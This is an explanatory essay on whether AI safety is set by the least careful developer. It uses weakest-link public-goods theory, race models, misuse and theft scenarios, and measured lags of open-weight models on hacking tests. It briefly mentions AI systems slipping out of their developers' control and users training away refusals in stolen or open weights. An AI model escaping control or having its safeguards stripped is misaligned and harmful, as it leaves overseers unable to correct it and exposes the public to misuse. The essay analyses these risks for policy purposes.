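# Weakest-link aggregation and whether AI safety is set by the least careful developer

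## What does it mean for safety to depend on the weakest link?

A weakest-link good is a shared good whose level equals the smallest contribution anyone makes to it. The standard example is a sea wall, which holds back water only up to the height of its lowest point. Economists have studied such goods since the early 1980s, with examples from flood defence, military alliances and computer security. The same idea now appears in arguments about artificial intelligence. If several companies are building systems that could do great harm, the least careful company might determine how safe everyone is.

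Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. Most have published a safety framework, which names the dangerous abilities the company will test its models for (such as helping to make biological weapons or carry out large-scale hacking) and the safeguards it intends to apply to a model that has them. A developer's standard is the set of safeguards it applies at a given level of capability, and standards differ because each company writes its own framework. The claim that the lowest standard determines how safe everyone is has a precise meaning in the theory of public goods, and in that sense it could easily be false. Anthropic's own policy contains a version of the claim, about the developers with the weakest protections.

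### Safety as a public good

A public good has two properties, which Cornes and Sandler (1994) defend in *Are Public-Goods Myths* as the ones that still matter. It is non-rival, meaning that one person's enjoyment of it leaves no less for anyone else, and non-excludable, meaning that nobody can keep it from people who have not paid. A lower chance of a pandemic that someone started with an AI model's help has both properties. My neighbour's safety from such a pandemic takes nothing from mine, and no company could sell that safety only to its subscribers. Some of what people call AI safety is different. A chatbot that gives sound medical advice is a better product, and its maker can charge for it.

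The cost of care, however, is private. A developer that tests a model for three more months, or turns away a lucrative but risky use, bears the expense itself, while everyone benefits, including its competitors. This tempts developers to free-ride, which means enjoying the benefit while others pay for it. The strength of that temptation depends on how the developers' separate efforts combine.

### Three ways of combining effort

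The textbook model adds the contributions up. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer set two other possibilities beside it. He called the rule that turns individual efforts into a shared level a "social composition function"; aggregation technology is another name for the same thing. With *x*₁ to *x*ₙ for the efforts of *n* parties and *X* for the shared level, the rules are:

- summation: *X* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*ₙ
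- best-shot: *X* = max(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ)
- weakest-link: *X* = min(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ)

Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* points out that a city's defences can follow any of the three rules. If the strength of a single wall depends on the total labour of its builders, the rule is summation. If the wall varies in height and attackers climb the lowest stretch, the rule is weakest-link. If the city has several walls and only the highest matters, the rule is best-shot.

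Hirshleifer's illustration, which Brooks retells in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, was an island called Anarchia. The island lies low, the sea may rise, and each inhabitant can build a dyke, but there is no government to make anyone build. Once the water tops the lowest dyke, it floods the whole island, so everyone has exactly as much protection as the least diligent builder provides.

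Suppose six parties make efforts of 9, 8, 7, 6, 5 and 2.

| Rule | Shared level | If the party at 2 moves to 3 | If the party at 9 moves to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summation | 37 | 38 | 38 |
| Best-shot | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| Weakest-link | 2 | 3 | 2 |

The numbers in the first column can't be compared directly, since 37 under one rule and 9 under another are not amounts of the same thing. The other two columns matter more. Under summation it makes no difference who improves, but under weakest-link only the party at the bottom can improve the outcome. The other five have together put 25 units into dyke that protects nobody.

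### What each rule does to incentives

Those 25 units will not last long, because each of the five can cut back to 2 and lose nothing. Each rule creates different incentives, so people's final efforts may be very different from their initial ones.

Under summation, a unit of effort from one party is a perfect substitute for a unit from another, so each party does less when others do more, and the total falls short of what would be best for the group. The problem is worse under best-shot because any effort below the highest adds nothing. Once one party has made the highest effort, the others stop altogether, but it remains unclear which party will have to make it.

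Under weakest-link aggregation, a party has no reason to free-ride, because doing less than the others lowers the shared level to its own effort, and it suffers along with everyone else. It also has no reason to do more than the others. Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, redrew a faulty diagram from his original article. In the corrected version, two parties match each other's effort up to the point where the less eager one doesn't want to do more.

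Each party has a level of effort it would choose if everyone had to match it. Any equal level of effort from zero up to the lowest of these choices is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no party can gain by changing its own effort alone. Cornes and Hartley (2007), in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games*, prove this for any number of players. All the parties prefer the higher equilibria to the lower ones, but their incentives don't guarantee that they will reach them.

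The obstacle is a lack of trust. Brooks reproduces a textbook game in which two players each choose whether to contribute, at a cost of 1, and each receives 2 if both do. A player who contributes alone loses 1, and one who stays out gets 0. Two outcomes are stable, one where both contribute and one where neither does. A player should contribute if he thinks the other is more than 50% likely to. If the game is extended to six players who must all contribute, each needs to think it more than 50% likely that all five others will. If he treats their choices as independent and equally likely, he needs about 87% confidence in each player (0.87 to the fifth power is roughly one half).

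A low shared level can have two causes. One party may prefer a level of 2 and would stay there whatever the others did. Or all six may be glad to go to 9 but stay at 2 because each expects the others to stay there. The two cases look the same from outside, but reassurance might raise the level in the second case and would not in the first.

Uncertainty about other people's costs makes the problem even harder. Barbieri and Malueg's *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information* studies a weakest-link good whose contributors each know only their own cost of providing it. There are again many equilibria, and even the best of them is inefficient. AI companies guard the details of their training and testing, so they look more like these contributors than like islanders who can see each other's dykes.

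In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested all three rules on human subjects. Theory predicted the least free-riding under weakest-link and the most under best-shot. When subjects moved in turn, the results strongly confirmed the prediction under all three rules. When they moved simultaneously, they made only partial progress towards the theoretical ideal. Varian's analysis explains why the order of play should matter. The first mover in a weakest-link game knows that the second will match him up to a point, so he can safely choose the best level that both will accept, which eliminates the bad equilibria.

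The best-shot game can produce very unequal payoffs. Roth and Erev (1995), in *Learning in Extensive-Form Games*, describe a version that Prasnikar and Roth ran. Player 1 chooses a quantity, then player 2 sees it and chooses another. Both benefit from the larger of the two, and each pays 82 cents for every unit he provides. If player 1 provides nothing, player 2's best reply is four units, and player 1 then earns $3.70 while player 2 earns 42 cents. Subjects played ten rounds against changing opponents, and by the tenth this was the most common outcome. Harrison and Hirshleifer had earlier found much the same, although they had not told their subjects that both players faced the same payoffs (Duffy and Feltovich, *Does observation of others affect learning in strategic environments?*).

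The encouraging results on weakest-link games come from small groups. Gillet and Van Vugt cite Harrison and Hirshleifer's experiment as confirmation for two-player games, and say that groups of three also do well. Later work on what experimenters call the minimum-effort game showed that larger groups do less well.

Brooks's more basic objection is that an islander can build a dyke all the way round his own plot, including the inland side. In Brooks's two-person version, each owner has half of a square island, and an owner who walls off his own half needs three sides of dyke instead of two. This can be wasteful, since the two owners may build five sides in all when four would be enough if they cooperated. But the careful owner stays dry whatever his neighbour does, so the lowest dyke no longer sets his safety. The objection is a good one, and it applies directly to AI. If a country or a company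 can protect itself against a model that somebody else released carelessly, the weakest-link rule fails for that risk.

### Between the sum and the minimum

Few real cases match any of the three rules exactly. A sloppy developer might do more damage than a careful one can make up for, but the careful one's work would still help. Economists model these intermediate cases in two ways.

Hirshleifer's, the simpler of the two, ranks the efforts from smallest to largest and takes a weighted sum, with smaller weights on larger efforts. If every weight is 1, the result is the plain sum, and if the smallest effort has a weight of 1 and the rest have 0, it is the minimum. With weights that halve at each step up the ranking (1, ½, ¼ and so on), the six efforts above give about 7.7.

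The other is the constant-elasticity form, usually shortened to CES, which Richard Cornes brought to the subject in 1993 and Cornes and Hartley later worked out in detail:

*X* = (*b*₁*x*₁^ρ + *b*₂*x*₂^ρ + … + *b*ₙ*x*ₙ^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The *b*'s are the parties' weights, and the parameter ρ (rho) governs how well one party's effort can substitute for another's. At ρ = 1 the formula is a weighted sum. It approaches the minimum as ρ falls towards minus infinity, and the maximum as ρ rises towards plus infinity. A good is weaker-link when ρ is below 1, which means that every effort counts but the lower ones count more.

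The table applies the formula to the same six efforts, each with a weight of one sixth, so ρ = 1 gives their average. The last column compares the effect of a small increase in effort by the party at 2 with the effect of an equal increase by the party at 9.

| ρ | Shared level | Value of extra effort at the bottom, relative to the top |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.2 | 1 |
| close to 0 | 5.6 | 4.5 |
| −1 | 4.8 | about 20 |
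| −5 | 2.9 | about 8,300 |
| minus infinity | 2 | only the bottom counts |

Even at ρ = −1, where the shared level is more than double the lowest effort, a little more care from the least careful developer raises that level about twenty times as much as the same amount from the most careful one. Someone could therefore reject the strict weakest-link claim about AI and still think the least careful developer should get most of the attention.

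Cornes and Hartley also find that when ρ is negative, care by one party can lead another to take more care rather than less. More effort by others then makes one's own effort more productive, and if ρ is low enough, this outweighs the usual temptation to ease off. Presumably, one party's neglect also makes the others' diligence less worthwhile.

Their other result is that Hirshleifer's hopeful conclusion about free-riding seems to need the strict minimum, and a small departure from it can undo a good deal. In their example, identical players each divide 12 units between themselves and the common good, and each player's satisfaction is what they keep multiplied by the shared level. Under the exact weakest-link rule, any common effort up to 6 is stable, and 6 is the best of these for everyone. When ρ is very low but finite, so that the rule is almost weakest-link, there is only one equilibrium.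 As ρ falls further, effort per player in that equilibrium approaches 4 with two players and about 1.7 with six. This is because when six players' efforts are level, an extra unit from one of them raises the shared level by only about a sixth of a unit, while that player gives up the whole unit.

### Who ends up doing the work

The examples so far have mostly treated the parties as alike, but AI developers differ in what they stand to lose from a catastrophe and in how costly caution is for them. Varian's model, which he built for computer systems maintained by many programmers and administrators, accounts for such differences. Party *i* gains *v*ᵢ if the system works and bears a cost of *c*ᵢ for each unit of effort, so the relevant quantity is the ratio of benefit to cost, *v*ᵢ/*c*ᵢ.

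Under summation and best-shot, the party with the highest ratio does all the work and the others free-ride. Under weakest-link, the party with the lowest ratio sets the level for everybody, even in the best equilibrium.

Suppose, for simplicity, that the chance of failure shrinks exponentially with effort, as *e*^(−*X*). Each developer then wants to keep adding effort until the chance of failure equals its cost divided by its benefit. If one developer has a benefit-to-cost ratio of 100 and another has a ratio of 10, then under summation the first does all the work and the chance of failure is 1%. Under weakest-link, the second determines the level of effort and the chance is 10%. Adding a third developer with a ratio of 4 changes nothing under summation but raises the chance of failure to 25% under weakest-link. Varian concludes that as more parties with differing costs join, systems become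 more reliable under summation and less reliable under weakest-link. This is probably the theory's most worrying result for an industry that new companies keep entering.

The party that sets the level may be the one for which care is most burdensome, perhaps because it has less money or is trying to catch up, or one that would bear little of the damage. It need not be reckless or ignorant. *v*ᵢ covers only what the developer itself stands to lose. Most of the people whom an AI catastrophe would harm neither work for a frontier developer nor own shares in one, so their losses do not enter the calculation unless a law or a court puts them there. Varian finds that, under weakest-link, making parties pay for whatever damage follows is not enough in general to produce the right level of effort. A negligence rule does produce it. Under that rule, a court fixes a level of due care, and a party that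 falls short of it pays for the failure. The fixed level also gives everyone the same number to aim at.

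## Which risks from frontier AI depend on the least careful developer?

The simplest model of the danger from several AI developers has no minimum in it. Suppose developer *i* causes a catastrophe in a given year with probability *p*ᵢ, independently of the others. The world gets through the year only if every developer does, so the total risk *P* is:

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ)

Since one failure is enough for disaster, this may look like a weakest-link rule. But taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

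ln(1 − *P*) = ln(1 − *p*₁) + ln(1 − *p*₂) + … + ln(1 − *p*ₙ)

Each developer adds its own risk regardless of how much the others add, so the aggregation rule is summation. When the individual risks are small, the total is close to their sum.

Five imaginary developers with annual risks of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 3% have a total annual risk of about 3.9%. If the riskiest developer halves its risk, the total falls to about 2.4%, but if the two safest close down, it falls only to about 3.7%. If each of the five instead has a risk of 0.8%, the total is still about 3.9%, but all contribute equally, and halving the risk at any one of them reduces the total to about 3.5%.

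How much developers' risks differ depends on how care reduces risk. If each extra unit of care halves a developer's risk, a developer at 3% is about five units behind one at 0.1%, and one more unit from the riskier developer removes thirty times as much risk as one more from the safer developer. Care then combines in the weaker-link way, even though the risks add up. If each unit removed a fixed amount of risk, it would make no difference who supplied it. So even without a minimum rule, the least careful developer dominates when risk falls steeply with care and some developers take much less care than others.

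Adding a sixth developer with a risk of 0.8% would raise the total risk from 3.9% to 4.7%, whereas under weakest-link aggregation, adding a developer as careful as the rest would not increase the risk.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses the additive rule to model a race between three companies. In this model, a company takes more care by going slower, which means spending a smaller share of its computing power on making its models more capable. When all three race, each spends 50% and the chance of catastrophe is 75%, a figure that Gan borrows from a forecasting group's scenario and does not offer as an estimate. A common rule holding all three to 0.06%, the share that is best for them jointly, would cut the chance to 6%. If one company adopts that share alone, its rivals slow to 35% and the chance falls to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction that the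 common rule achieves. If the rivals stayed at 50%, the chance would be about 61% by Gan's formula, so one company's restraint lowers the risk somewhat even if nobody follows.

### Misuse and theft

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, a 2025 Oxford-led report by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, sorts safety work by the same three rules. It puts shared standards for assessing AI systems under summation, which it calls aggregate effort, because without broad participation developers can move to countries with lighter rules. Basic safety capacity and monitoring in every country go under weakest-link. Breakthroughs such as formal verification (proving mathematically that a program behaves as intended) go under best-shot.

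The reason given for the weakest-link entry is that unsafe development in one place could endanger everyone, much as a disease can cross borders. This is also true of the product formula, where the rule is summation. It shows that safety is a public good, but not how developers' efforts combine. A weakest-link rule holds only if the harm comes in at the lowest point, as the sea comes over the lowest dike on Anarchia, and this varies from one threat to another.

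Deliberate misuse of a released model is the clearest case. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon can try several models and use whichever one provides it. Suppose there are 100 would-be attackers, 20 on each of five equally capable models. Safeguards stop 95% of attackers on each of the first four models and 50% on the fifth. If nobody switches, 14 attackers succeed. If everyone stopped on the first four models moves to the fifth, 52 succeed, close to the 50 that a strict minimum rule would give. Raising the share stopped on the first four models to 99% would then prevent fewer than two of those 52 successes, while raising it to 95% on the fifth would cut the total to about nine.

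This result depends on attackers switching to the least guarded model, so anything that prevents switching weakens the rule. An attacker may not know which model has the poorest safeguards, or may be unable to get access to it. The model must also be good enough for the job, which depends on how far followers trail the leaders. Many harmful users do damage by accident or on impulse, and they mostly use the assistant they already have. For them, the rule is close to summation. Others can also put up their own defenses, like Brooks's islander, who walls off his own plot. If companies that make DNA to order screen their customers, or if software firms fix a flaw before an attacker exploits it, the public has some protection even if the least guarded model helps the attacker.

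Theft works similarly, but the rule depends on the thief. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model and train away its refusals. A thief who wants any model above a certain level of capability will look for the worst-defended developer that has one, so the weakest-link rule applies among those developers. A thief who wants the best model has only one target, so security at the other companies doesn't matter. A well-funded intelligence agency might attack all the companies at once. If it needs to succeed only once, the product formula applies again, with *p*ᵢ as the chance that it breaks into company *i*.

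Theft also creates a weakest link within each company. A developer may train its model to refuse every dangerous request, but this won't help against someone who has stolen the weights. Its protection against misuse by a capable thief can therefore be no stronger than its security.

### Loss of control

An advanced system might act against its developer's intentions in a way that people cannot stop. The harm would extend beyond the company responsible. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) says that all players would bear the catastrophe, "winner and loser alike". Economists disagree about how the dangers from separate projects combine. Gan adds them up, which makes sense if each company can have its own accident.

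Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, makes the opposite assumption. Every developer faces the same unknown threshold for how few restrictions a system can have before it causes a catastrophe. If *x*ᵢ measures how few restrictions developer *i* imposes, the total risk is *F*(max *x*ᵢ), where *F*(*x*) is the probability that the threshold lies at or below *x*. This is a true weakest-link rule because the total risk depends only on the least restrained developer.

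Polborn's historical parallel is the fear among physicists in the 1940s that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. If that had been possible, a cautious bomb programme in one country would not have protected anyone from a less cautious one elsewhere.

Unlike Hirshleifer's islanders, Polborn's developers have a reason to do less than their neighbours, because they also compete for a prize and a system with fewer restrictions is more likely to win it. A developer that is stricter than its loosest rival reduces its chance of winning without gaining any safety, so it relaxes until it matches that rival. In every pure-strategy equilibrium (one in which nobody randomises), all the developers therefore choose the same level of caution, even if they value the prize differently. Complete recklessness is always an equilibrium, but whether a cautious level can also be one depends only on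 the developer that values the prize most.

Competition can create a substantial risk of catastrophe even when the prize is small. In Polborn's numerical example, winning is worth a tenth as much as each developer would lose in a catastrophe. Developer *i* wins with probability *x*ᵢ^α divided by the sum of everyone's *x*^α, so a higher α (alpha) gives a stronger system a larger advantage. With two developers, the chance of catastrophe in the best equilibrium is about 7% when α = 3 and about 42% when α = 30, while a developer with no rival would take no risk.

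*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms, with the danger coming from the more capable one. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and public preparedness, rises at a steady rate. If the leading firm's capability is above the threshold, both firms face a chance of disaster, which rises or stays the same as the gap between that capability and the threshold widens. The other firm adds no danger until it overtakes the leader. The least restrained developer sets the risk here too, but in this model that developer is the more capable firm.

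Fudenberg and Koh mainly study equilibria in which firms respond to current capabilities and the current threshold. They find that racing is the only such equilibrium when the danger is low. When the danger is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and firms can hold back out of self-interest. At intermediate levels of danger, both racing and restraint are stable, which resembles the coordination problem in a weakest-link game.

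Which of these models fits better depends partly on what would cause a loss of control. If it would come from a mistake in one company's training or monitoring, summation describes the risk better. If every sufficiently powerful system is dangerous under current methods, the developer that builds the most powerful system determines the outcome. Nobody yet knows which account is correct, and both may well be partly right.

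### A race in which only the winner's care counts

In an older model, the risk of disaster depends directly only on how careful the winning team is. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagine *n* teams racing to build the first true AI, which they assume will be extremely powerful. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ (mu), and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

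A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is "enmity". At *e* = 0 it doesn't mind which team succeeds, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The calculation is easiest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. The team values winning instead of a rival at *s* × *e*, so its expected gain is ε*se*/μ. Its expected loss is ε/*n*, because the chance of disaster rises by ε if it wins. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives *s* = μ/(*en*), or full safety if that exceeds 1.

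If each team knows only its own capability *x*, each chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1) in equilibrium, again up to a maximum of 1. If all capabilities are public, the leading team chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, up to the same maximum, where Δ (delta) is its lead over the second team. The table uses these formulas with μ = 2, meaning the range of capabilities is twice the largest advantage a team can get by dropping its precautions.

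| What the teams know | Enmity | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 1 | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 1 | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 1 | 42% | 67% |
| Nobody's capability | 0.5 | 0% | 20% |
| Their own capability | 0.5 | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's capability | 0.5 | 23% | 45% |

Less enmity between teams always reduces the danger. More teams generally increase it, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case, only weak teams cut corners on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more entrants. At μ = 5 and *e* = 0.5, for example, going from two teams to five lowers the danger from 3% to about 1.3%.

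Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that it is safest for teams not to know where they stand, because they then can't tell that they are behind or that a rival is close.

In this model, when teams know only their own capability, safety rises with capability and the most capable team wins. The winner is therefore the most careful team, or tied for most careful, so the model does not support the idea that the least careful team decides everything. The danger remains because competition leads even the most careful team to take less care than it would alone.

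The weak point is the assumption that a single developer wins and ends the race. Polborn objects to it because several developers will have competing systems. Today's industry looks more like Polborn's version, since several companies sell comparable models at the same time.

### Pressure on rivals

In all these models, a careless developer can do harm without causing any accident itself, by giving its rivals a reason to take less care. This changes the rivals' efforts before any aggregation rule combines them, so even under summation one developer can matter far more than its own share of the risk suggests.

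In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, written when all three were at OpenAI, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) describe how a company that spends less on safety and security can develop faster, which lowers its rivals' expected place in the race. The rivals then have a reason to spend less too. The cuts could continue until winning is barely worth anything. Everyone might end up in roughly the same place as before, but with more dangerous systems.

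They are more hopeful than Armstrong and colleagues, whose teams simply arrive at the equilibrium. Askell and colleagues look for conditions under which companies would cooperate, meaning that each keeps up an acceptable level of care while still competing in other ways. They name five that help:

- developers trust each other
- they have much to gain from mutual care
- a company that takes care alone does not lose much
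- a company that breaks ranks does not gain much
- everyone loses heavily if nobody takes care

Several of these conditions depend on how developers' efforts combine. Under a weakest-link rule, for example, a company loses more by being the only careful one, but it also gains less by being careless when the others are careful.

Reassuring companies that others will be careful would help only if they cut corners because they expect others to, not because they prefer to. Askell and colleagues' definition of a collective action problem covers both cases, because it requires only that each party do better by defecting given what it expects the others to do. The usual definition is stricter and requires that each party do better by defecting whatever the others do.

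They also admit that the premise could be wrong. In many markets, companies that come second do better because they can learn from the pioneer's research and mistakes. Drug companies do gain from speed, yet they do not generally race to the bottom on safety. They think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and customers make drug companies bear more of the cost of a failure.

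Economists disagree about whether more competitors would increase the pressure. In Gan's calculations, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two companies, 75% with three and 81% with four. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms moves resources from safety to speed, and that beyond a critical number, firms race even though reaching their goal has negative expected value for them.

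Polborn's earlier model gives the opposite result. If no one values the prize more than avoiding the catastrophe, the risk is highest with two competitors, and going from two to five lowers the chance of catastrophe from about 7% to 4.5% when α = 3.

The aggregation rule explains part of this difference. In Gan's main version, each company is responsible for a third of the danger when there are three companies and a quarter when there are four, so each has less reason to slow down. In Polborn's model, a developer that goes beyond the others raises the risk of the whole catastrophe by itself, however many rivals it has. More rivals also make a small relaxation less likely to win the prize. Merging companies to reduce the danger would therefore make sense under Gan's assumptions but could increase it under Polborn's, unless the merger left only one developer.

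Findings on secrecy also conflict. Armstrong and colleagues find that knowledge of capabilities makes a race more dangerous, but Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their latest systems for a while. In Armstrong's model, teams choose their level of safety once, so they can use information only to decide how hard to race. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms keep watching and reacting to each other, so a firm that hides a system can build up a lead before its rival can respond.

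Developers can also be wrong about their rivals. *Information Hazards in AI Races* cites work by Stafford and colleagues in which an actor that overestimates its rival invests too much in capability. It also cites work by Bimpikis and colleagues in which an actor that learns it is far behind gives up, which lowers the risk.

### Research that anyone can use

Some safety work benefits everyone once a single developer has done it. If one laboratory finds a reliable way to detect deception in a model and publishes it, the others don't need to find it again. Discovery is therefore best-shot, meaning that the outcome depends on the best result, and a careless company that does no research doesn't make that result worse. The same is true of defensive tools, such as a better method for finding and fixing security flaws.

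Once discovered, a safety method that relies on developers protects nobody until they use it. If using it takes time or makes a model less attractive to customers, the least careful developer may not use it, leaving its systems as dangerous as before. Best-shot research can then leave a weakest-link or additive problem in place. It helps most when the method has so few drawbacks that even a reluctant company adopts it, or when it protects the public without the developer's cooperation.

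Companies and governments may also keep safety findings to themselves because the findings could help others build stronger models. Blomquist and colleagues describe a "safety-capability paradox", in which safety work often needs advanced capabilities or produces them. For example, better tools for understanding what happens inside a model could improve oversight and also help a company build a stronger model. Blomquist and colleagues think that testing methods, incident procedures and shutdown mechanisms are easier to separate from capability, and so presumably easier to share, than alignment research, which tries to make systems pursue the goals people intend.

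### When developers fail together

Developers' failures are probably not independent, although the product formula assumed they were. Frontier developers buy chips and rent data centres from some of the same suppliers, train on much of the same text and copy each other's methods. If a popular safety technique has a hidden flaw, it may fail at every company that uses it.

Correlation between developers' failures can change the total risk only within limits. The chance that at least one developer causes a catastrophe is at least the largest individual risk and at most the sum of all the risks. For the five developers whose risks ran from 0.1 to 3%, the total is between 3 and 3.9%, so the riskiest developer accounts for most of it whether or not failures are independent. For the five with equal risks of 0.8%, the total can be anywhere from 0.8 to 4%.

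Total risk is at its lower limit when a more careful developer fails only in circumstances where the least careful one would fail too. Total risk then equals the largest risk from any single developer, which is the weakest-link rule. Polborn's shared threshold is an example. A common cause of failure can therefore produce the weakest-link rule even when each company runs separate systems.

Correlation can make the world less safe. The lower total assumes that each developer's own risk stays the same and that a single failure does all the damage. Suppose instead that society could recover from one failure but not from five at once. If each developer has an independent 0.8% risk of failing in a given year, the chance that all five fail in the same year is about one in 30 billion. If they fail together or not at all, it is 0.8%.

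The least careful party may be a shared supplier rather than a developer. If five companies keep their weights with the same cloud provider, a break-in there could expose all five companies' weights, and no company can make its weights safer than the provider's security allows. Raising the least careful developer's standards would not reduce that risk.

Correlation can also make developers less careful. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that a race to the bottom becomes more likely as firms' technologies become more correlated. Polborn's model shows one way this could happen. When all developers face the same threshold, a careful one can relax to the level of its least careful rival without adding to the risk.

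## Do laggards matter when the leaders hold the strongest models?

A follower is a developer whose best model can do roughly what the leaders' models could do some months earlier. A laggard is a developer whose safeguards are well below those of its peers for a model of the same capability. The two often go together, but a follower can be careful, and the developer with the best model can be a laggard.

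The distinction matters because a model can do only the harm it is capable of. Suppose that helping someone attack a power grid takes a model of capability *c*₀ or better. Write *s*ᵢ for developer *i*'s standard and *c*ᵢ(*t*) for the capability of its best model at time *t*. If attackers can choose freely among models, the protection against this attack is:

*X*(*t*) = min { *s*ᵢ : *c*ᵢ(*t*) ≥ *c*₀ }

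The level of protection is set by the lowest standard among the developers whose models are good enough for the job, which may be well above the lowest in the industry. While only one company has such a model, protection depends on that company's standard alone, however careless the others are. Each additional company that develops one either lowers the minimum or leaves it unchanged.

### Why leaders usually reach the dangers first

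The case for worrying mainly about the leaders rests on the economics of training. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) model how a model's performance depends on investment. An investment *i* buys *f*ₕ(*i*) computing operations, a number that depends on the price of hardware. Those operations produce a model with performance *p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)), which also depends on how good the algorithms are. Hardware and algorithms both improve over time, so each year it costs less to reach a given level of performance (the access effect) and a given sum buys a better model (the performance effect).

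The improvement that lets a small company reproduce last year's best model therefore also lets the biggest spender build a better one. That spender keeps its lead and reaches new capabilities first, including dangerous ones. Leaders have also raised their spending faster than everyone else and largely stopped publishing their methods. On this account, a careless follower's model is not very dangerous at first. By the time it is, the leaders may have used their stronger models to find and repair the software flaws it could exploit.

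Pilz and colleagues caution that a leader may not notice what its model can do until the public already has it. Some fields may also favour the attacker so heavily that a better model helps little. They doubt that even a very good protein predictor could easily find cures for toxins designed with a somewhat weaker one. Not every dangerous capability needs a huge budget, either. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth of the computing that OpenAI used for its language model GPT-3 in the same period. In a field like that, a small developer could be the first to reach a dangerous capability.

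The main objection is that the lead is temporary, because the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls quickly. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Pilz and colleagues report that the computing power a dollar buys doubled about every two years, while better algorithms halved the computing needed for image recognition every nine months. Together, those rates halve the cost of a fixed level of performance about every six and a half months and cut it to a tenth in just under two years. Their language-model example fits this pattern, since GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020 and the company Mosaic claimed to match it two years later for a tenth of that.

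Some followers also release their models as open weights, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. This has benefits, such as privacy for users and access for safety researchers. But *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the British government's AI Security Institute, explains that the developer can then no longer watch for misuse, ban users, improve the safeguards or withdraw the model, and that users can often train away its refusals, as someone who stole the weights could. In the formula above, the developer's *s*ᵢ falls close to zero for anyone who can run the model, even if the developer was careful up to the day of release, and it stays there whatever the company later decides.

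### How many months behind?

The available measurements compare open-weight models with closed ones, which users can access only through the developer. This only approximates a comparison of careless developers with careful ones, since a closed model can also have poor safeguards.

The best open-weight models lagged the best models of any kind by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026, according to the research group Epoch AI, up from three months between January 2023 and October 2025. Epoch AI compared the models on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into a single number. For each day, it took the best open-weight model then available and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. This method is lenient, because an open model counts as caught up if it beats the older one in at least 5%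 of the statistical resamples. When Epoch AI required a strictly higher score, the lag grew to six months. Epoch AI says the true gap may be wider, since leading companies don't always release their best models and open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their makers tune them to the public ones.

UK AISI measured hacking ability directly, first on 70 short tasks ranging from novice to expert level. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on these as the best closed models from four months earlier. The institute also had models attack a simulated corporate network, a 32-step task that it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours, and GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released nearly seven months before it. Together, these results put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind closed models, compared with six to ten months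 for open models released between January and September 2025.

UK AISI warns against extending this result beyond hacking. It also says the result does not predict how soon open models will match Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Those two models appeared in April 2026 and brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability UK AISI had seen.

The warning seems justified, because even a single model's lag depends on the test. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), found that the model matched a closed one from four months earlier in hacking, but one from six months earlier overall. On a public set of programming problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75%, not far below Mythos Preview's 90%. On a private programming test that CAISI wrote, the scores were 42% and 80%.

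The Chinese company Moonshot AI soon followed with a stronger open model, Kimi K3. It launched the model in July 2026 and, as TechInformed reported, has since released the weights. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps in the simulated attack, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models finished it in six and seven. At that rate, if attempts succeed independently, an attacker who makes ten has a 65% chance that at least one works, although on a real network the failures might alert somebody.

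Other estimates fall in the same range. Lyptus Research found that open models trail by about 5.7 months in the length of hacking task they can complete, according to The Decoder. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives the newest figure, from October 2026. It puts Z.ai's later model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability, which combines about fifteen tests.

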